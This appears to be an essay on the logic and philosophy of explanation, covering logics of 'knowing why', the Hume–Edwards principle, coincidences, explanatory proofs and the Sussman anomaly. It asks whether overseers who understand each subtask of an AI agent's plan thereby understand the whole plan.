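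Suppose that Frank went because the manager told him to, and that Mary stayed because the manager told her to. Someone who knows both reasons still doesn't know why the manager chose Frank over Mary. But if Λ contains the pairing tautology, Ky φ and Ky ¬ψ together imply Ky(φ ∧ ¬ψ), so the contrast counts as known. That is a good reason to leave the tautology out if the formula is meant to express the contrastive question. The same problem arises when a reviewer asks why an agent ran the database move first rather than the deletion. The reviewer can know why the move started at noon (a slot was free) and why the deletion did not (someone had locked the disk) without knowing whether anything in the system would keep them in that order next time.

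Wei mentions a related view in philosophy that treats understanding as compression. Someone who understands a subject has a compact representation of its structure from which they can recover the details, not just a long list of disconnected facts. By that standard, a list of twenty separate explanations for twenty subtasks is close to the opposite of understanding the plan. The critic's tautology belongs in Λ only when an overseer asks for such a list.

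### Causal explanations

Another weakness of the repair is that it uses DISTY twice. Xu and colleagues doubt that DISTY holds when "why" asks for a cause, and they use a flagpole as a counterexample. Let p be "the shadow is ten metres long" and q be "the pole is ten metres tall". Someone can know why p (the pole and the sun produce a shadow of that length) and why p → q (the geometry of the situation). By DISTY, that person knows why q, but the shadow's length did not cause the pole's height.

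One response is to give up DISTY. The pairing tautology can then stay in Λ, but although a person may know why it is true, why φ and why ψ, no rule lets us infer that they know why φ ∧ ψ. This response has a serious drawback, because the uncontroversial direction, from Ky(φ ∧ ψ) to Ky φ, also relied on DISTY.

Xu and colleagues suggest a less drastic change, replacing the ordinary implication with a causal conditional. This avoids the flagpole problem, since the shadow's length does not cause the pole's height and so there is no causal conditional from p to q to explain. But the pairing tautology is not a causal claim either. If the agent deletes the backups and moves the database, the conjunction of the two follows from them by logic, and neither event causes it to be true. The revised DISTY would therefore not apply to the pairing tautology, and the repair would stop at its second step.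 Anyone who wants the conjunction principle for causal explanations has to assume it separately.

The logician Alexander Bochman does exactly that. Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, use his account to make sense of Aristotle's distinction between knowing that and knowing why. Write φ ⇒ ψ for "knowing that φ leads to knowing why ψ". The relation obeys these rules, among others:

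| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Strengthening | If φ entails ψ, and ψ ⇒ ρ, then φ ⇒ ρ. |
| Weakening | If φ ⇒ ψ, and ψ entails ρ, then φ ⇒ ρ. |
| And | If φ ⇒ ψ and φ ⇒ ρ, then φ ⇒ ψ ∧ ρ. |

The conjunction principle also holds for two facts with different causes. Suppose φ₁ ⇒ ψ and φ₂ ⇒ ρ. Since φ₁ ∧ φ₂ entails both φ₁ and φ₂, Strengthening gives φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ⇒ ψ and φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ⇒ ρ. The And rule then gives φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ⇒ ψ ∧ ρ.

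This result follows from the account without DISTY. In an example from Eelink and colleagues, clouds cause rain. Someone who sees rain, and knows that it rains only when it is cloudy, can deduce that it is cloudy. But the rain does not explain the clouds, so knowledge why does not always carry over from one fact to another that it is known to imply.

This shows that a causal account can include the conjunction principle, but it is a postulate of the account. Eelink and colleagues motivate the link between explanation and deduction with the thought that if smoking causes cancer, it also causes the symptoms of cancer. That example supports Weakening more than And. A philosopher who thinks a mere coincidence has no cause would reject And.

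Either way, the link from the subtasks to the goal is still missing. Under these rules, an overseer who knows why the agent carried out both storage jobs also knows why anything that logically follows from the agent's having done them is true. But the plan's safety doesn't logically follow from that. To know why the plan is safe, the overseer also needs a causal rule about how the two jobs affect each other, and neither job's explanation includes one.

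### Understanding in degrees

Some philosophers set a fairly low standard for knowing why. On their view, a child who hears from a firefighter that faulty wiring caused a fire may know why the house burned but not understand why, because the child can't say how faulty wiring starts a fire. An overseer who has read a subagent's short summary is often in a similar position.

Wei proposed in 2024 that understanding why takes two explanations at different levels. In symbols, the person must satisfy

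∃t₁ ∃t₂ K(t₂:(t₁:φ)),

where t₁ explains φ, and t₂ explains why t₁ explains φ. This makes conjunctions harder than before. Even if the bundle (c·t)·s counts as an explanation of φ ∧ ψ, understanding also takes an explanation of why that bundle explains the conjunction. A person who can explain why t accounts for φ and why s accounts for ψ has said nothing yet about the bundle.

Wei's logic of 2026 replaces the two levels with a whole scale. Every explanation t has a grade gr(t), which is a whole number, and Uⁿ φ means that the agent understands why φ at level n. Level 1 takes the place of Ky, level 2 represents ordinary understanding, some higher level represents a scientist's, and ideal understanding means reaching every finite level. The parts of the logic that matter for conjunction are:

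| Name | Content |
|---|---|
| Truth condition for Uⁿ φ | The agent knows that φ, and one explanation of grade n or more explains φ at every linked world. |
| Grade of a combination | gr(t·s) is at least the smaller of gr(t) and gr(s). |
| Grade of the self-evident constant | gr(c) = 1 |
| DISTU | Uⁿ(φ → ψ) → (Uⁿ φ → Uⁿ ψ) |
| DEG | Uⁿ φ → Uᵐ φ, for any m lower than n |
| NE | from φ ∈ Λ, infer U¹ φ |

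Suppose that the pairing tautology is in Λ, so that the critic has won the earlier argument, and that an overseer understands φ and ψ at level 2. The overseer is then guaranteed only level 1 for the conjunction. Wei does not state this consequence, which is derived here from the definitions in the table. The positive half is short:

1. U¹(φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ))), by NE.
2. U¹ φ and U¹ ψ, from level 2 by DEG.
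3. U¹(φ ∧ ψ), by using DISTU twice at level 1.

To reach level 2 by the same route, the overseer would need level-2 understanding of the pairing tautology, and NE provides only level 1.

A model shows that no other route exists. Take one world where p and q are true. Let a explain p and b explain q, both with grade 2, and let c explain the members of Λ. Let every combined explanation t·s have exactly the smaller of the two grades, and let nothing explain more than the definitions force it to. Then (c·a)·b explains p ∧ q, with grade 1. The logic has three operations that could produce a better explanation:

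- Application gives grade 2 only when both of its inputs have grade 2 and one of them explains an implication. The only formulas with grade-2 explanations are p and q, and neither is an implication.
- Wei's logic does include sums, but a sum always has a lower grade than either of its members. No explanation in the model has a grade above 2, so every sum has grade 1 or 0.
- An operation written "!" raises grades to 2, but it applies only to explanations of statements of the form K χ. Everything with an explanation in this model follows by propositional logic from p, q and Λ, and no statement K χ does.

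So U² p and U² q are true, but U²(p ∧ q) is false. Giving a and b higher grades makes no difference, because any sums that then reach grade 2 still explain only p or q.

This is weaker evidence about conjunctions than it looks. The same reasoning guarantees someone with level-2 understanding of why p ∧ q only level 1 for p, because the tautology that splits a conjunction also has a grade-1 explanation. It would be strange if people understood why two things happened together but usually barely understood why one of them happened. The drop comes from fixing gr(c) at 1, and it occurs in any inference that passes through Λ. Most people probably understand the pairing tautology about as well as they understand anything, and if the overseer has another explanation of it, with grade 2, DISTU gives level 2 for the conjunction.

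To reach level n for the goal statement G by DISTU, an overseer needs level n for the implication from the subtasks to G. Someone with level 4 for every subtask but level 1 for that implication is guaranteed only level 1 for the plan's success, however well they understand the pairing tautology. Here the low level reflects a real gap in understanding, because people often don't know why completing the subtasks would achieve the goal.

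Wei's logic also compares agents, using the formula (i ≻ j)φ for "i understands why φ better than j". Each comparison concerns a single formula, so the ranking of two agents can differ from one formula to another. Suppose a specialist understands at level 3 why each of two subtasks went well, but understands only at level 1 how they serve the goal. A generalist understands all three at level 2, and both understand the pairing tautology thoroughly. The specialist then understands each subtask better than the generalist does, but the generalist may understand better why the plan worked. Ranking reviewers by how well they understand the parts will not necessarily find the best reviewer of the whole.

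According to Xu and colleagues, the engineer who can't tell whether the dependency rule or the longest-first rule put the jobs in order does not know why they are in that order. But if both candidate explanations have grade 2, Wei's definitions allow their sum to have grade 1, which is enough for level 1. Including sums therefore means that level 1 is not quite the same as Ky, and an overseer at that level may still be undecided between several explanations.

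### Knowing what would have made a difference

Another tradition explains an outcome by identifying what would have prevented it. Finkbeiner and Siber, in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, build a logic of knowing why on this idea. It combines the usual knowledge operator K with operators for time and a counterfactual conditional, "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true". Following the philosopher David Lewis, they count this conditional as true, roughly, if ψ holds in the runs of the system that make φ true with the smallest changes.

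Their main example is a simplified hiring system with two agents, Applicant and Recruiter. In each round, Recruiter picks a preferred job field and gender while Applicant simultaneously applies with a job field and gender. Applicant gets an offer if both match. In one version of the system, Applicant sees Recruiter's preferences after the round, and in the other they stay hidden. Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT when Recruiter wanted a woman for sales. If Applicant sees the preferences, it knows that applying for sales would have led to an offer. If they are hidden, then for all Applicant knows, Recruiter wanted a woman for accounting, and applying for sales would have failed too.

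Finkbeiner and Siber write the stronger requirement as a formula in which, after every refusal, there are particular attributes that Applicant knows would have brought an offer. A weaker requirement is that Applicant knows only that some attributes would have brought one. The system with hidden preferences satisfies only the weaker requirement. Hintikka drew the same distinction between knowing that there is an answer and knowing of a particular answer that it is right.

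To test conjunctions, suppose that someone knows why e happened if e did happen and they know that a particular possible change would have prevented it. Setting gender aside, suppose also that a second recruiter sees the same application. One recruiter wanted applicants for sales, the other wanted applicants for accounting, and Applicant applied for IT. Applicant learns both preferences afterwards and so knows why neither recruiter made an offer.

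Under this definition the conjunction principle holds, but too easily, because whatever prevents one part of a conjunction prevents the conjunction. An application for sales would have prevented the first refusal, so it would also have prevented "the first refused and the second refused". Anyone who knows why one part is true, and merely knows that the other part is true, therefore counts as knowing why both are. If the second recruiter's preference were hidden, Applicant would still count as knowing why both refused, while having no idea why the second one did. Explanations here pass from the parts to the conjunction but not from the conjunction to its parts, which is the reverse of Xu and colleagues' logic with their sample Λ.

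One can ask for more, namely a change that would have prevented both parts. Applicant knows one change that would have won over the first recruiter and another that would have won over the second, but nobody can apply for sales and accounting on the same form. No change within Applicant's control would have brought both offers, and with this stricter definition the conjunction principle fails. (One has to exclude impossible changes, because in this logic a counterfactual about an impossible situation is automatically true.)

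Both definitions are useful for checking plans. Suppose a company lost its data because the agent deleted the backups and the move then corrupted the database. Investigators can use any change that would have prevented this combination, such as keeping the backups. But an overseer who wants to know why a plan succeeded needs to know how the subtasks fit together. Pointing out that the plan would have failed without one subtask does not explain this, and it is true of nearly every subtask.

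The approach has a practical advantage, because Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can decide, for any system with finitely many states, whether it meets a requirement of this kind. A designer with a good enough model of an agent's software could therefore check in advance whether the overseer will always know, when a job fails, of a change that would have saved it.

### Explanations divided among several overseers

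In Finkbeiner and Siber's logic, two people who observe the same things can differ in what they can explain, because each has their own standard for which alternative runs count as close to the actual one. If Applicant won't consider runs in which Applicant's gender is different, Applicant cannot explain some refusals that Recruiter can. The differences are usually larger when several overseers share a plan, because each has also looked at different subtasks.

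The critic's tautology doesn't help when one overseer knows why φ and another knows why ψ, just as it didn't help a main agent whose subagents held the explanations. Anyone who knows why φ ∧ ψ also knows why φ and why ψ, by the tautologies that split a conjunction. So as long as each overseer can explain only one part, neither can explain the conjunction, whatever else Λ contains.

People who can all explain the same fact may explain it differently. Xu and colleagues leave group knowledge to later work, but they observe that "everyone knows why φ" could mean that all share one explanation or that each has some explanation. Common knowledge, where everyone knows that everyone knows and so on, allows more readings, since each further "knows why" may require a new explanation. The ambiguity can matter for a plan that will run again. If two reviewers approve the order of the jobs, one because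 of the jobs' dependencies and the other because of their lengths, they will expect different things when the database shrinks.

Overseers can also pool what they know. In logic, a group has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from its members' combined information, meaning whatever is true at all the worlds that no member can rule out. By analogy, a group has distributed knowledge why φ if one explanation covers φ at all those worlds. This can give the group an explanation that no member had. Suppose the engineer has seen in the log that the move ran first, but can't tell which of the two rules was responsible. A colleague hasn't seen the log but knows that the deletion was the longer job. Together they can rule out the longest-first rule, so the dependency rule must have set the order.

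Liu and Wang (2025) work out this kind of pooling for abilities in *Distributed Knowing How*. In one of their examples, a patient has two health problems. One doctor is sure only of the first, and another is sure only of the second. The right treatment for each problem depends on whether the patient also has the other, so neither doctor knows how to cure even the problem they are sure of. Together they know how to cure both, because their combined information tells them which two treatments to give.

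The doctors succeed only because Liu and Wang assume that neither treatment affects the other. In their model, the possible outcomes of a joint action are those that all its component actions allow. If one person opens a door while another closes it, no outcome is left, so the joint action is impossible. A central axiom of earlier logics of group ability lets separate groups combine what each can bring about in one step. Liu and Wang note that this axiom is no longer valid once plans have several steps.

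Another of their examples is closer to the case of explaining a plan. One mathematician knows how to prove a lemma, and a second knows how to prove a theorem if the lemma is true. Together they know how to prove the theorem, because the first can prove the lemma and the second can then use it. The second mathematician already knows how to get from the lemma to the theorem. Two overseers could divide an explanation in the same way if one knows why φ and the other knows why φ → G, but not if one knows why φ, the other knows why ψ, and neither has looked at how φ and ψ relate to G. Pooling their information would rule out some worlds, but it would not create an explanation that neither overseer had.

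Pooling information also helps less if people differ in what they can follow. In Xu and colleagues' models, whether something explains a fact is a fact about the world, the same for everyone, but in Wei's 2026 logic an explanation may be available to one agent and not to another. An overseer of the database move might give every relevant record to an overseer of the backups, who still couldn't understand them.

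Luo and colleagues' model gives a condition for such a handover to work. If the listener can't justify some premise or step, the explainer can use the listener's feedback to try another explanation. They prove that such a conversation ends with the listener able to justify the claim, provided the explainer knows of an explanation that the listener understands. Two specialists with little shared background may have no such explanation, and each will then have to take the other's part of the plan on trust.

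## Whether explaining every part explains the whole

The pairing tautology belongs in Λ only if a list of reasons for the parts can explain the whole. Philosophers have argued about whether it can since at least the eighteenth century, mainly because a well-known argument for the existence of God depends on the answer. Their examples are mostly physical objects and chance meetings, though later ones include mathematical proofs.

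### Twenty particles and five people in New York

In the *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the Scottish philosopher David Hume gives the argument to a character called Demea. In outline it runs:

1. Whatever exists has a cause or reason for its existence.
2. If we trace causes backwards, we either reach a being that exists necessarily or go on for ever.
3. If the chain goes on for ever, each member has a cause in the member before it, but nothing causes the chain as a whole.
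4. The whole chain needs a cause or reason as much as any single thing does, because we can still ask why this chain existed rather than another, or none.
5. Without a necessary being there is no cause outside the chain, and neither chance nor nothing could have produced it.
6. So a necessary being exists.

Another character, Cleanthes, attacks step 4. He argues that each part of the chain already has a cause, and that uniting the parts into a whole, as people unite several counties into one kingdom, is "an arbitrary act of the mind" and changes nothing in the world. If he had shown someone the cause of each of twenty particles of matter, he says, it would be unreasonable to then ask for the cause of all twenty together.

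Paul Edwards, in *A Critique of the Cosmological Argument* (1959), replaced the particles with people. Five visitors from the Arctic are standing on a street corner in New York. The first came because she dislikes the polar cold. The second is her husband, who does not want to live without her, and the third is their son, who is too small to have a say. The fourth answered a newspaper advertisement for a television appearance, and the fifth is a private detective following the fourth. Edwards thinks it would be absurd to then ask why the group is in New York, because there is no group over and above the five people. He thinks the word "series" misleads us into looking for one more object to explain, because it is a noun like "dog".

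Edwards reasons the same way about infinite chains. A finite stack of books with nothing under it would fall. In an infinite stack, every book would have another beneath it, so no book would lack support, and Edwards sees nothing besides the books that could need it.

Philosophers now call the general claim that explaining every member of a collection explains the collection the Hume–Edwards principle. *Against the Cosmological Argument*, a study of the original passage's legacy, reports that some scholars find the objections to Demea persuasive and others find them overrated.

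In Edwards's example, three of the five reasons refer to another member of the group. The list therefore explains why the family is together and why the detective is near the fourth visitor, but not why the family and the other two are on the same corner at the same time. The main issue in the finite case is whether this needs an explanation.

### Why a conjunction holds

A more recent argument for the principle comes from work on grounding. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first, even if the first does not cause it. For example, the existence of Socrates grounds the existence of the set whose only member is Socrates. In the logic of ground that Kit Fine and others developed, two facts together fully ground their conjunction. "The first visitor and the fourth visitor are in New York" is true because the first is there and the fourth is there, and no further fact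 is needed to explain it. This supports Edwards's conclusion without relying on his claim that groups are nothing more than their members.

De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, accepts that conjunctions hold because of their conjuncts. In the paper's account, every explanation has a source, a result, and a general pattern that links them. When a rock breaks a window, the source is the throw, the result is the breakage, and the link is that objects with enough mass and speed break glass. For a conjunction, the sources are the two conjuncts and the link is the general fact that conjuncts ground their conjunctions.

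If explanations can be chained, the causes of the parts also explain the whole. The cold and the advertisement would then explain why the first and fourth visitors are both in New York. De Rizzo notes that philosophers disagree about whether a causal explanation can be chained to a non-causal one.

He also distinguishes a true "because" statement from the act of explaining something to somebody. "It is true that snow is white because snow is white" is correct, but saying it would hardly ever help anyone. A defender of the Hume–Edwards principle can therefore hold that the list of reasons explains the whole, while admitting that a listener may learn nothing from hearing the list.

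### Endless chains and circles

The philosopher William Rowe replied to Hume and Edwards that, for things that depend on other things for their existence, asking why each one exists is different from asking why there are any at all. If reality were only an endless chain of dependent things, each member would be explained by its predecessor, but saying that there have always been dependent things would not explain why there are any. Rowe also explained why the principle that explaining every part explains the whole is tempting. If one cause outside a collection produced every member, explaining each member also explains why there are any.

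Rowe's argument needs a strong premise of its own. *Dore on Rowe on the Cosmological Argument* (2022) quotes a 1983 reply in which Clement Dore states the premise as the claim that if each member of an infinite set is explained by another member, only a cause outside the set can explain why the set has any members. Dore applies this to the set of things at least as large as a quark. A cause outside that set would have to be smaller than a quark or have no size, and it is hard to see why a general principle about explanation should guarantee that such a cause exists.

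Pruss (2009), in *Leibnizian Cosmological Arguments*, has an example that avoids this difficulty, because everyone agrees that there is an outside cause. A cannon fires at noon and the ball lands at 12:01. For each time *t* between the two, let *p*ₜ describe the state of the ball at *t*, including its position and momentum. However close *t* is to noon, there is a time *t*\* with

12:00 < *t*\* < *t*,

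and the state of the ball at *t*\*, together with the laws of motion, explains its state at *t*. Noon itself is not in the collection, so there is no first state, and every state in the flight has an explanation in an earlier one. By the Hume–Edwards principle these explanations account for the whole flight, although none of them mentions the cannon. Pruss considers that absurd. He uses the case against a weaker principle as well, which he credits to Campbell, that explaining every part *might* be enough to explain the whole.

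Pruss's second argument does not depend on intuitions about cannons. Suppose that *p*₂ explains *p*₁, *p*₃ explains *p*₂, and so on without end, and that explaining each fact in this way explains the whole series. Let *r* be the conjunction of the odd-numbered facts and *q* the conjunction of the even-numbered ones. *q* contains an explanation of each part of *r*, since *p*₂ explains *p*₁, *p*₄ explains *p*₃, and so on. By the same reasoning, *q* explains *r*. But *r* also contains an explanation of each part of *q*, since *p*₃ explains *p*₂, *p*₅ explains *p*₄, and so on, so *r* explains *q*. Two different facts would then explain each other and together explain everything in the series.

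Small circles of explanation have the same problem. If Bob is at the party because Jenny is, and Jenny is there because Bob is, we still do not know why the two of them are there.

In a later blog post, *A cosmological argument from the Hume-Edwards Principle*, Pruss (2022) observes that all the effective counterexamples to the principle involve an infinite regress or a circle. One could therefore keep the principle and conclude that such regresses and circles are impossible, and that there must therefore be a first cause. This would turn Hume's and Edwards's own principle against them. Pruss used to think this argument was weak, but now suspects he underestimated how compelling the principle is.

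Pruss concedes that the principle may be true for finite collections without circles. If we trace the causes back from any of the twenty particles and no particle comes up twice, we must leave the collection within twenty steps. A full list of explanations must therefore mention something outside the collection.

An agent's plan has a finite number of subtasks, so the reasons for them can't form an infinite regress, but they can form a circle. For example, two parts of a program may store dates in the same format, each because the other does. This explains why the formats match, but not why that format is used. If the format turns out to be bad, an overseer can't learn from either part's justification who chose it or what for.

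### Coincidences

Some finite groups with no circular explanations are also hard to explain as wholes. The philosopher David Owens imagines booking a cruise and finding an old enemy on board. Each of them had a reason to book, but there seems to be no reason why they ended up on the same ship. On a traditional view, which Owens and Elliott Sober hold in some form, events are coincidental if none of them causes another and they share no important cause. (Unimportant causes don't count because everything has the Big Bang as a remote cause.) If that is right, the meeting has no cause even though each booking does, and the Hume–Edwards principle fails even where Pruss is willing to grant it.

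Pruss would disagree. If someone explained, one by one and without circular reasoning, why each of a hundred visitors was on Edwards's street corner, he would accept this as an explanation of why a hundred visitors were there. He adds that it might not be the best explanation, since someone could have arranged for them all to come as extras in a film.

The traditional view also has counterexamples. Bhogal, in *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation* (2020), discusses one from Tamar Lando. A boy throws a ball too high, and it bounces off a piano on one balcony and then off a piano on another, striking the high A on both. Lando and Bhogal count that as a coincidence, although a single throw caused both notes. De Rizzo disagrees, because striking the first note helped to send the ball to the second. He accepts a modified case as a coincidence, in which a child throws a toy aeroplane that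 splits in two, and each part strikes the high A on a different piano. He also describes a case where there is no coincidence even without a common cause. Someone fires a bullet parallel to the ground, and at the same moment the cartridge case drops from the same height. Without air resistance, the two land together. They would also do so if unconnected people had released them, and it would be no coincidence, because gravity accelerates both equally. Looking for common causes is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether events belong together.

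The three philosophers diagnose the piano coincidences differently, Lando and Bhogal with the ball in mind and De Rizzo with the aeroplane:

| Philosopher | What is missing when both pianos sound the high A |
|---|---|
| Lando | The throw caused both notes, but it does not explain why they match. |
| Bhogal | The throw explains the match, but badly, because the explanation is too specific. |
| De Rizzo (aeroplane version) | The throw explains both notes, but no general pattern covers the two of them jointly. |

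Bhogal distinguishes two ways to describe what happened. The particular proposition is that the ball struck the high A on the first piano and the high A on the second. The matching proposition is that it struck the same note on both. The exact force, angle and spin of the throw explain the particular proposition well. They explain the matching proposition poorly, because the ball could have struck the same note twice in many other ways, such as by hitting the low G on each piano. He makes this exact with two measures of how well A explains B:

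- **Precision** is the share of physically possible worlds with A in which A explains B.
- **Robustness** is the share of physically possible worlds with B in which A explains B.

Another of Lando's cases shows how large the difference can be. A hundred urns each contain balls numbered from 1 to 100. A machine draws a ball at random from the first urn and then draws one from the urn with that number. It draws ball 4, and then ball 4 again from the fourth urn. A complete physical account of these draws would be equally precise for "ball 4 both times" and "the same number both times". But there are a hundred equally likely ways for the numbers to match, and the account would cover only one of them, so it would be a hundredth as robust for "the same number both times" as for "ball 4 both times".

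Sometimes a fact about the whole has a better explanation than the combined explanations of its parts. In the eighteenth century John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. In principle one could explain each year's result by explaining every birth separately, but the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that this would make the record look like a gigantic coincidence. Evolution explains the pattern without the details of any particular year. Natural selection tends to equalise the numbers of the two sexes at maturity, and because more boys than girls die in infancy, more boys have to be born.

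De Rizzo objects that a coincidence doesn't require a match. If the two pianos had sounded an A and a B, that would have been just as much a coincidence, only a less striking one. In his view, the grounding principle that conjunctions hold because of their conjuncts is true but far too general to remove a coincidence, since it applies to any two facts. Only a general pattern that covers the facts jointly can do that, as the law of gravitation does for the bullet and the cartridge case. De Rizzo doubts that anyone can fully define this kind of unification, which is a weakness in the account, though some cases are clear. On his view, Edwards is right that the five stories explain why all five visitors are in New York, but they don't show that the visitors' being there together is more than a coincidence.

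Bhogal suggests that the difference between saying a coincidence has no explanation and saying it has a dull one may be close to verbal. That seems about right for the aeroplane and the two pianos, where people could disagree about which to say while agreeing on everything that physically happened. But the choice does determine whether the Hume–Edwards principle is true of finite groups without circles. The principle holds for those groups if dull explanations count; otherwise, the cruise is a counterexample.

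What people should expect next depends on which explanation they have, whatever they call the list of separate causes. The evolutionary explanation gives them a reason to expect the next year's births to resemble those of the previous 82 years, but knowing only the separate causes of those births does not.

People also have to decide whether to keep looking for an explanation. Griffiths (2007), writing with Joshua Tenenbaum, defines a coincidence as an event that gives some support to an alternative to the causal theory people currently favour, but not necessarily enough for them to accept it. Suppose that a hidden organiser would make the gathering in New York 500 times more likely, but that the odds of there being one were 1 to 10,000 beforehand. Seeing the gathering raises the odds to

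500 × 1/10,000 = 1/20.

These odds are too low to justify believing in the organiser, but they may justify asking a few questions. Cosmologists are in a similar position. Dark energy and dark matter now make up similar shares of the universe's energy, although at most other times one or the other dominates. Some cosmologists accept that we live at a special time, while others build models that would explain the match. Anyone who stops at the separate explanations may miss a common one.

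### Proofs that check and proofs that explain

People sometimes explain an event by pointing to something that could have gone differently. Mathematical facts could not have been different, so proofs are a good test of whether an explanation is more than a set of correct steps.

Hume supplies an early example just after the twenty particles. A third character, Philo, points out that the digits of any multiple of 9 add up to 9 or to a smaller multiple of 9. The digits of 369, for instance, add up to 18. A casual observer may put this down to chance or design, Philo says, but a skilled algebraist can show that it is necessary. For a three-digit number with digits *a*, *b* and *c*,

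100*a* + 10*b* + *c* = 9(11*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b* + *c*),

so the number and the sum of its digits always differ by a multiple of 9. Someone who checks 18, 27, 36 and so on can be certain of each result without knowing why they all come out alike.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that most people who want to understand a proof are not satisfied with checking that every step is correct. They also want to know why the steps come in that order rather than another (*Science and Method*, 1908).

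Two proofs of one formula show the difference. De Rizzo takes them from Marc Lange, who has written on coincidences in mathematics. The formula gives the sum of the first *n* whole numbers:

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

One proof treats even and odd values of *n* separately. If *n* is even, pair the first number with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on. This gives *n*/2 pairs that each add up to *n* + 1, so the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. If *n* is odd, there are (*n* − 1)/2 such pairs and a middle number, (*n* + 1)/2, left over. The total is

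(*n* + 1)(*n* − 1)/2 + (*n* + 1)/2,

which also simplifies to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Every step is valid, but it looks like luck that the two calculations end in the same formula.

The other proof is to write the sum S forwards, write it backwards underneath, and add the columns. There are *n* columns and each adds up to *n* + 1, whether *n* is even or odd. So 2S = *n*(*n* + 1), and halving both sides gives the formula. Lange and De Rizzo hold that this proof shows why the even and odd cases agree, because one pattern covers both. Some mathematical facts have no known proof of this kind. The thirteenth digit of π and the thirteenth digit of *e* are both 9 (counting the digit before the decimal point), and it seems one can only calculate each and compare them.

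The difference may not lie in the proofs themselves. Kardeş and DeDeo (2025), in *Explaining Necessary Truths*, note that a fully formal proof can have tens of thousands of steps, all equally forced, and ask why people single out a few as the reason. They propose that reasoners with limited capacity pick whatever made the problem simpler. If nothing did, reasoners may cite a mistake they had to undo, saying that the claim must be true because assuming otherwise led to a contradiction.

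Kardeş and DeDeo tried the idea on logic puzzles with four true-or-false variables and exactly one solution, using the language model GPT-4o in place of human subjects. The model had to solve each puzzle and name one variable as the main reason for the solution. Random guessing would pick any given variable 25% of the time. When one condition of the puzzle fixed a variable outright, the model named that variable in 52% of runs. When the model had backtracked from a wrong assumption, it named the variable it had been wrong about in 36% of runs. The researchers treat these figures as a proof of concept, not as evidence about people.

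A mistake depends on the solver's route through the puzzle, and a solver who began elsewhere might have named a different variable. Feeling that one understands why the steps come in a certain order is therefore not enough to show that one does. Even so, the two proofs of the sum formula are not equal, because the second covers every *n* with one argument, regardless of who reads it or what mistakes they made on the way.

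### Several explanations of one fact

In a coincidence, several facts each have their own explanation. A single fact can also have several explanations, and in *Conjunctive Explanations* (2023), Schupbach and Glass introduce a collection of work on when it is better to accept them together. They call the combined explanation a conjunctive explanation, though it explains a single fact rather than a conjunction of facts.

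Accepting two explanations has a cost. The pair is less simple than either member, and it cannot be more probable, since

P(E₁ ∧ E₂) ≤ P(E₁).

This is one reason many philosophers advise inferring only the best explanation. Schupbach and Glass reply that a combination may make up for the loss, for example by being more informative or deeper. Among the contributors to their book, Leah Henderson argues that explanations that really compete always exclude each other at some level, while Igor Douven thinks it can be rational to accept even incompatible explanations together.

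Frank Keil's chapter, the most useful one for thinking about plans, argues that explanations of what something is for and how it works often inform each other. Suppose an agent always tests a program before releasing it. The purpose is to keep faulty versions away from customers, and the mechanism is that the release script will not start without a test report. An overseer needs to know the mechanism to tell whether the order will hold next time, and the purpose to tell whether changing the order would matter. Knowing both also lets the overseer see that an empty test report would let the script start without protecting any customers.

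### Errands and designs

Edwards's view is close to correct for some plans. If a user asks an agent to renew a library book, order printer paper and cancel a subscription, the reasons for the three errands fully explain the list. If the paper is out of stock, the other two errands are as justified as before. If an overseer asked why these three belong together, the best answer would be that the user wanted all of them.

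Other plans are designs, where the point of the plan is some relation between the subtasks. Suppose an agent books flights for five colleagues, and they all land in Denver on Tuesday morning. The agent may have chosen the cheapest flight for each traveller, so that each booking has a good reason and the joint arrival is a coincidence. Or it may have chosen flights that arrive before a meeting at two o'clock, so that one reason covers all five. The bookings look the same either way. But if an airline cancels one of the flights, an agent looking for the cheapest seat may book one for Wednesday, while an agent planning for the meeting will not. For a design, the views of Bhogal and De Rizzo fit better than Edwards's, because the user cares that the arrivals coincide, and the separate reasons for the bookings don't explain that well.

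A match can also have a single explanation that nobody intended, like the multiples of 9. If planes from all five cities reach Denver only in the mornings, the matching arrivals are neither a coincidence nor evidence that the agent knew about the meeting. An overseer who thought the agent had planned them would discover the mistake only when the airlines added an evening flight.

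## When correct subplans do not make a correct plan

Every traveller gets to Denver whether the five flights land together by luck or by design. Other plans succeed or fail depending on how their subtasks relate to each other. The combined plan can fail even when each subplan is correct, in the sense that it would reach its own goal if the agent ran it from the starting state. Long plans also fail because small errors add up, but the failures in this section can happen without an error in any part.

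### Three blocks on a table

The best-known example is the Sussman anomaly, which dates from the early 1970s, when researchers tested planning programs on toy blocks. Gerald Sussman described it in work on a program called HACKER. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal has two parts, putting A on B and putting B on C. The planner can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

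From the starting position, each part of the goal has a short and correct plan:

- To get A onto B, move C to the table and then put A on B.
- To get B onto C, put B on C, since both are clear.

If the planner runs the first plan, A ends up on B. To move B onto C, the planner must then take A off B, undoing what it has just achieved. If the planner begins with the second plan, it builds a tower with B on C and C on A. To put A on B, it then has to get A out from the bottom, which means taking B off C.

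Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, traces the trouble to what Sussman called a linear assumption. Planners of the time worked as if goals could be achieved one after another, with each plan starting where the last one stopped. Tate adds the holding period, the time for which a goal has to stay true once the planner has achieved it. "A is on B" has to hold until the end, but the planner has to take A off B before it can move B, which breaks the holding period. STRIPS, another early planner, did not detect this. It put B on C and then had to put A back on B, using five operations where three would do. HACKER checked for such breaks and tried the opposite order, but this caused a second break, and it ended up with the same five operations as STRIPS.

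The three-step solution contains nothing new. Dyer, in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, points out that its first and last steps come from the subplan for A on B, while the middle of the plan comes from the subplan for B on C. There are only three ways to merge the two subplans without changing the order inside either:

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| C to the table, A onto B, B onto C | The last step is impossible, because A is on top of B. |
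| B onto C, C to the table, A onto B | The second step is impossible, because B is on top of C. |
| C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | Both parts of the goal are true. |

A reviewer who studied either subplan for as long as they liked would not find the right order in it.

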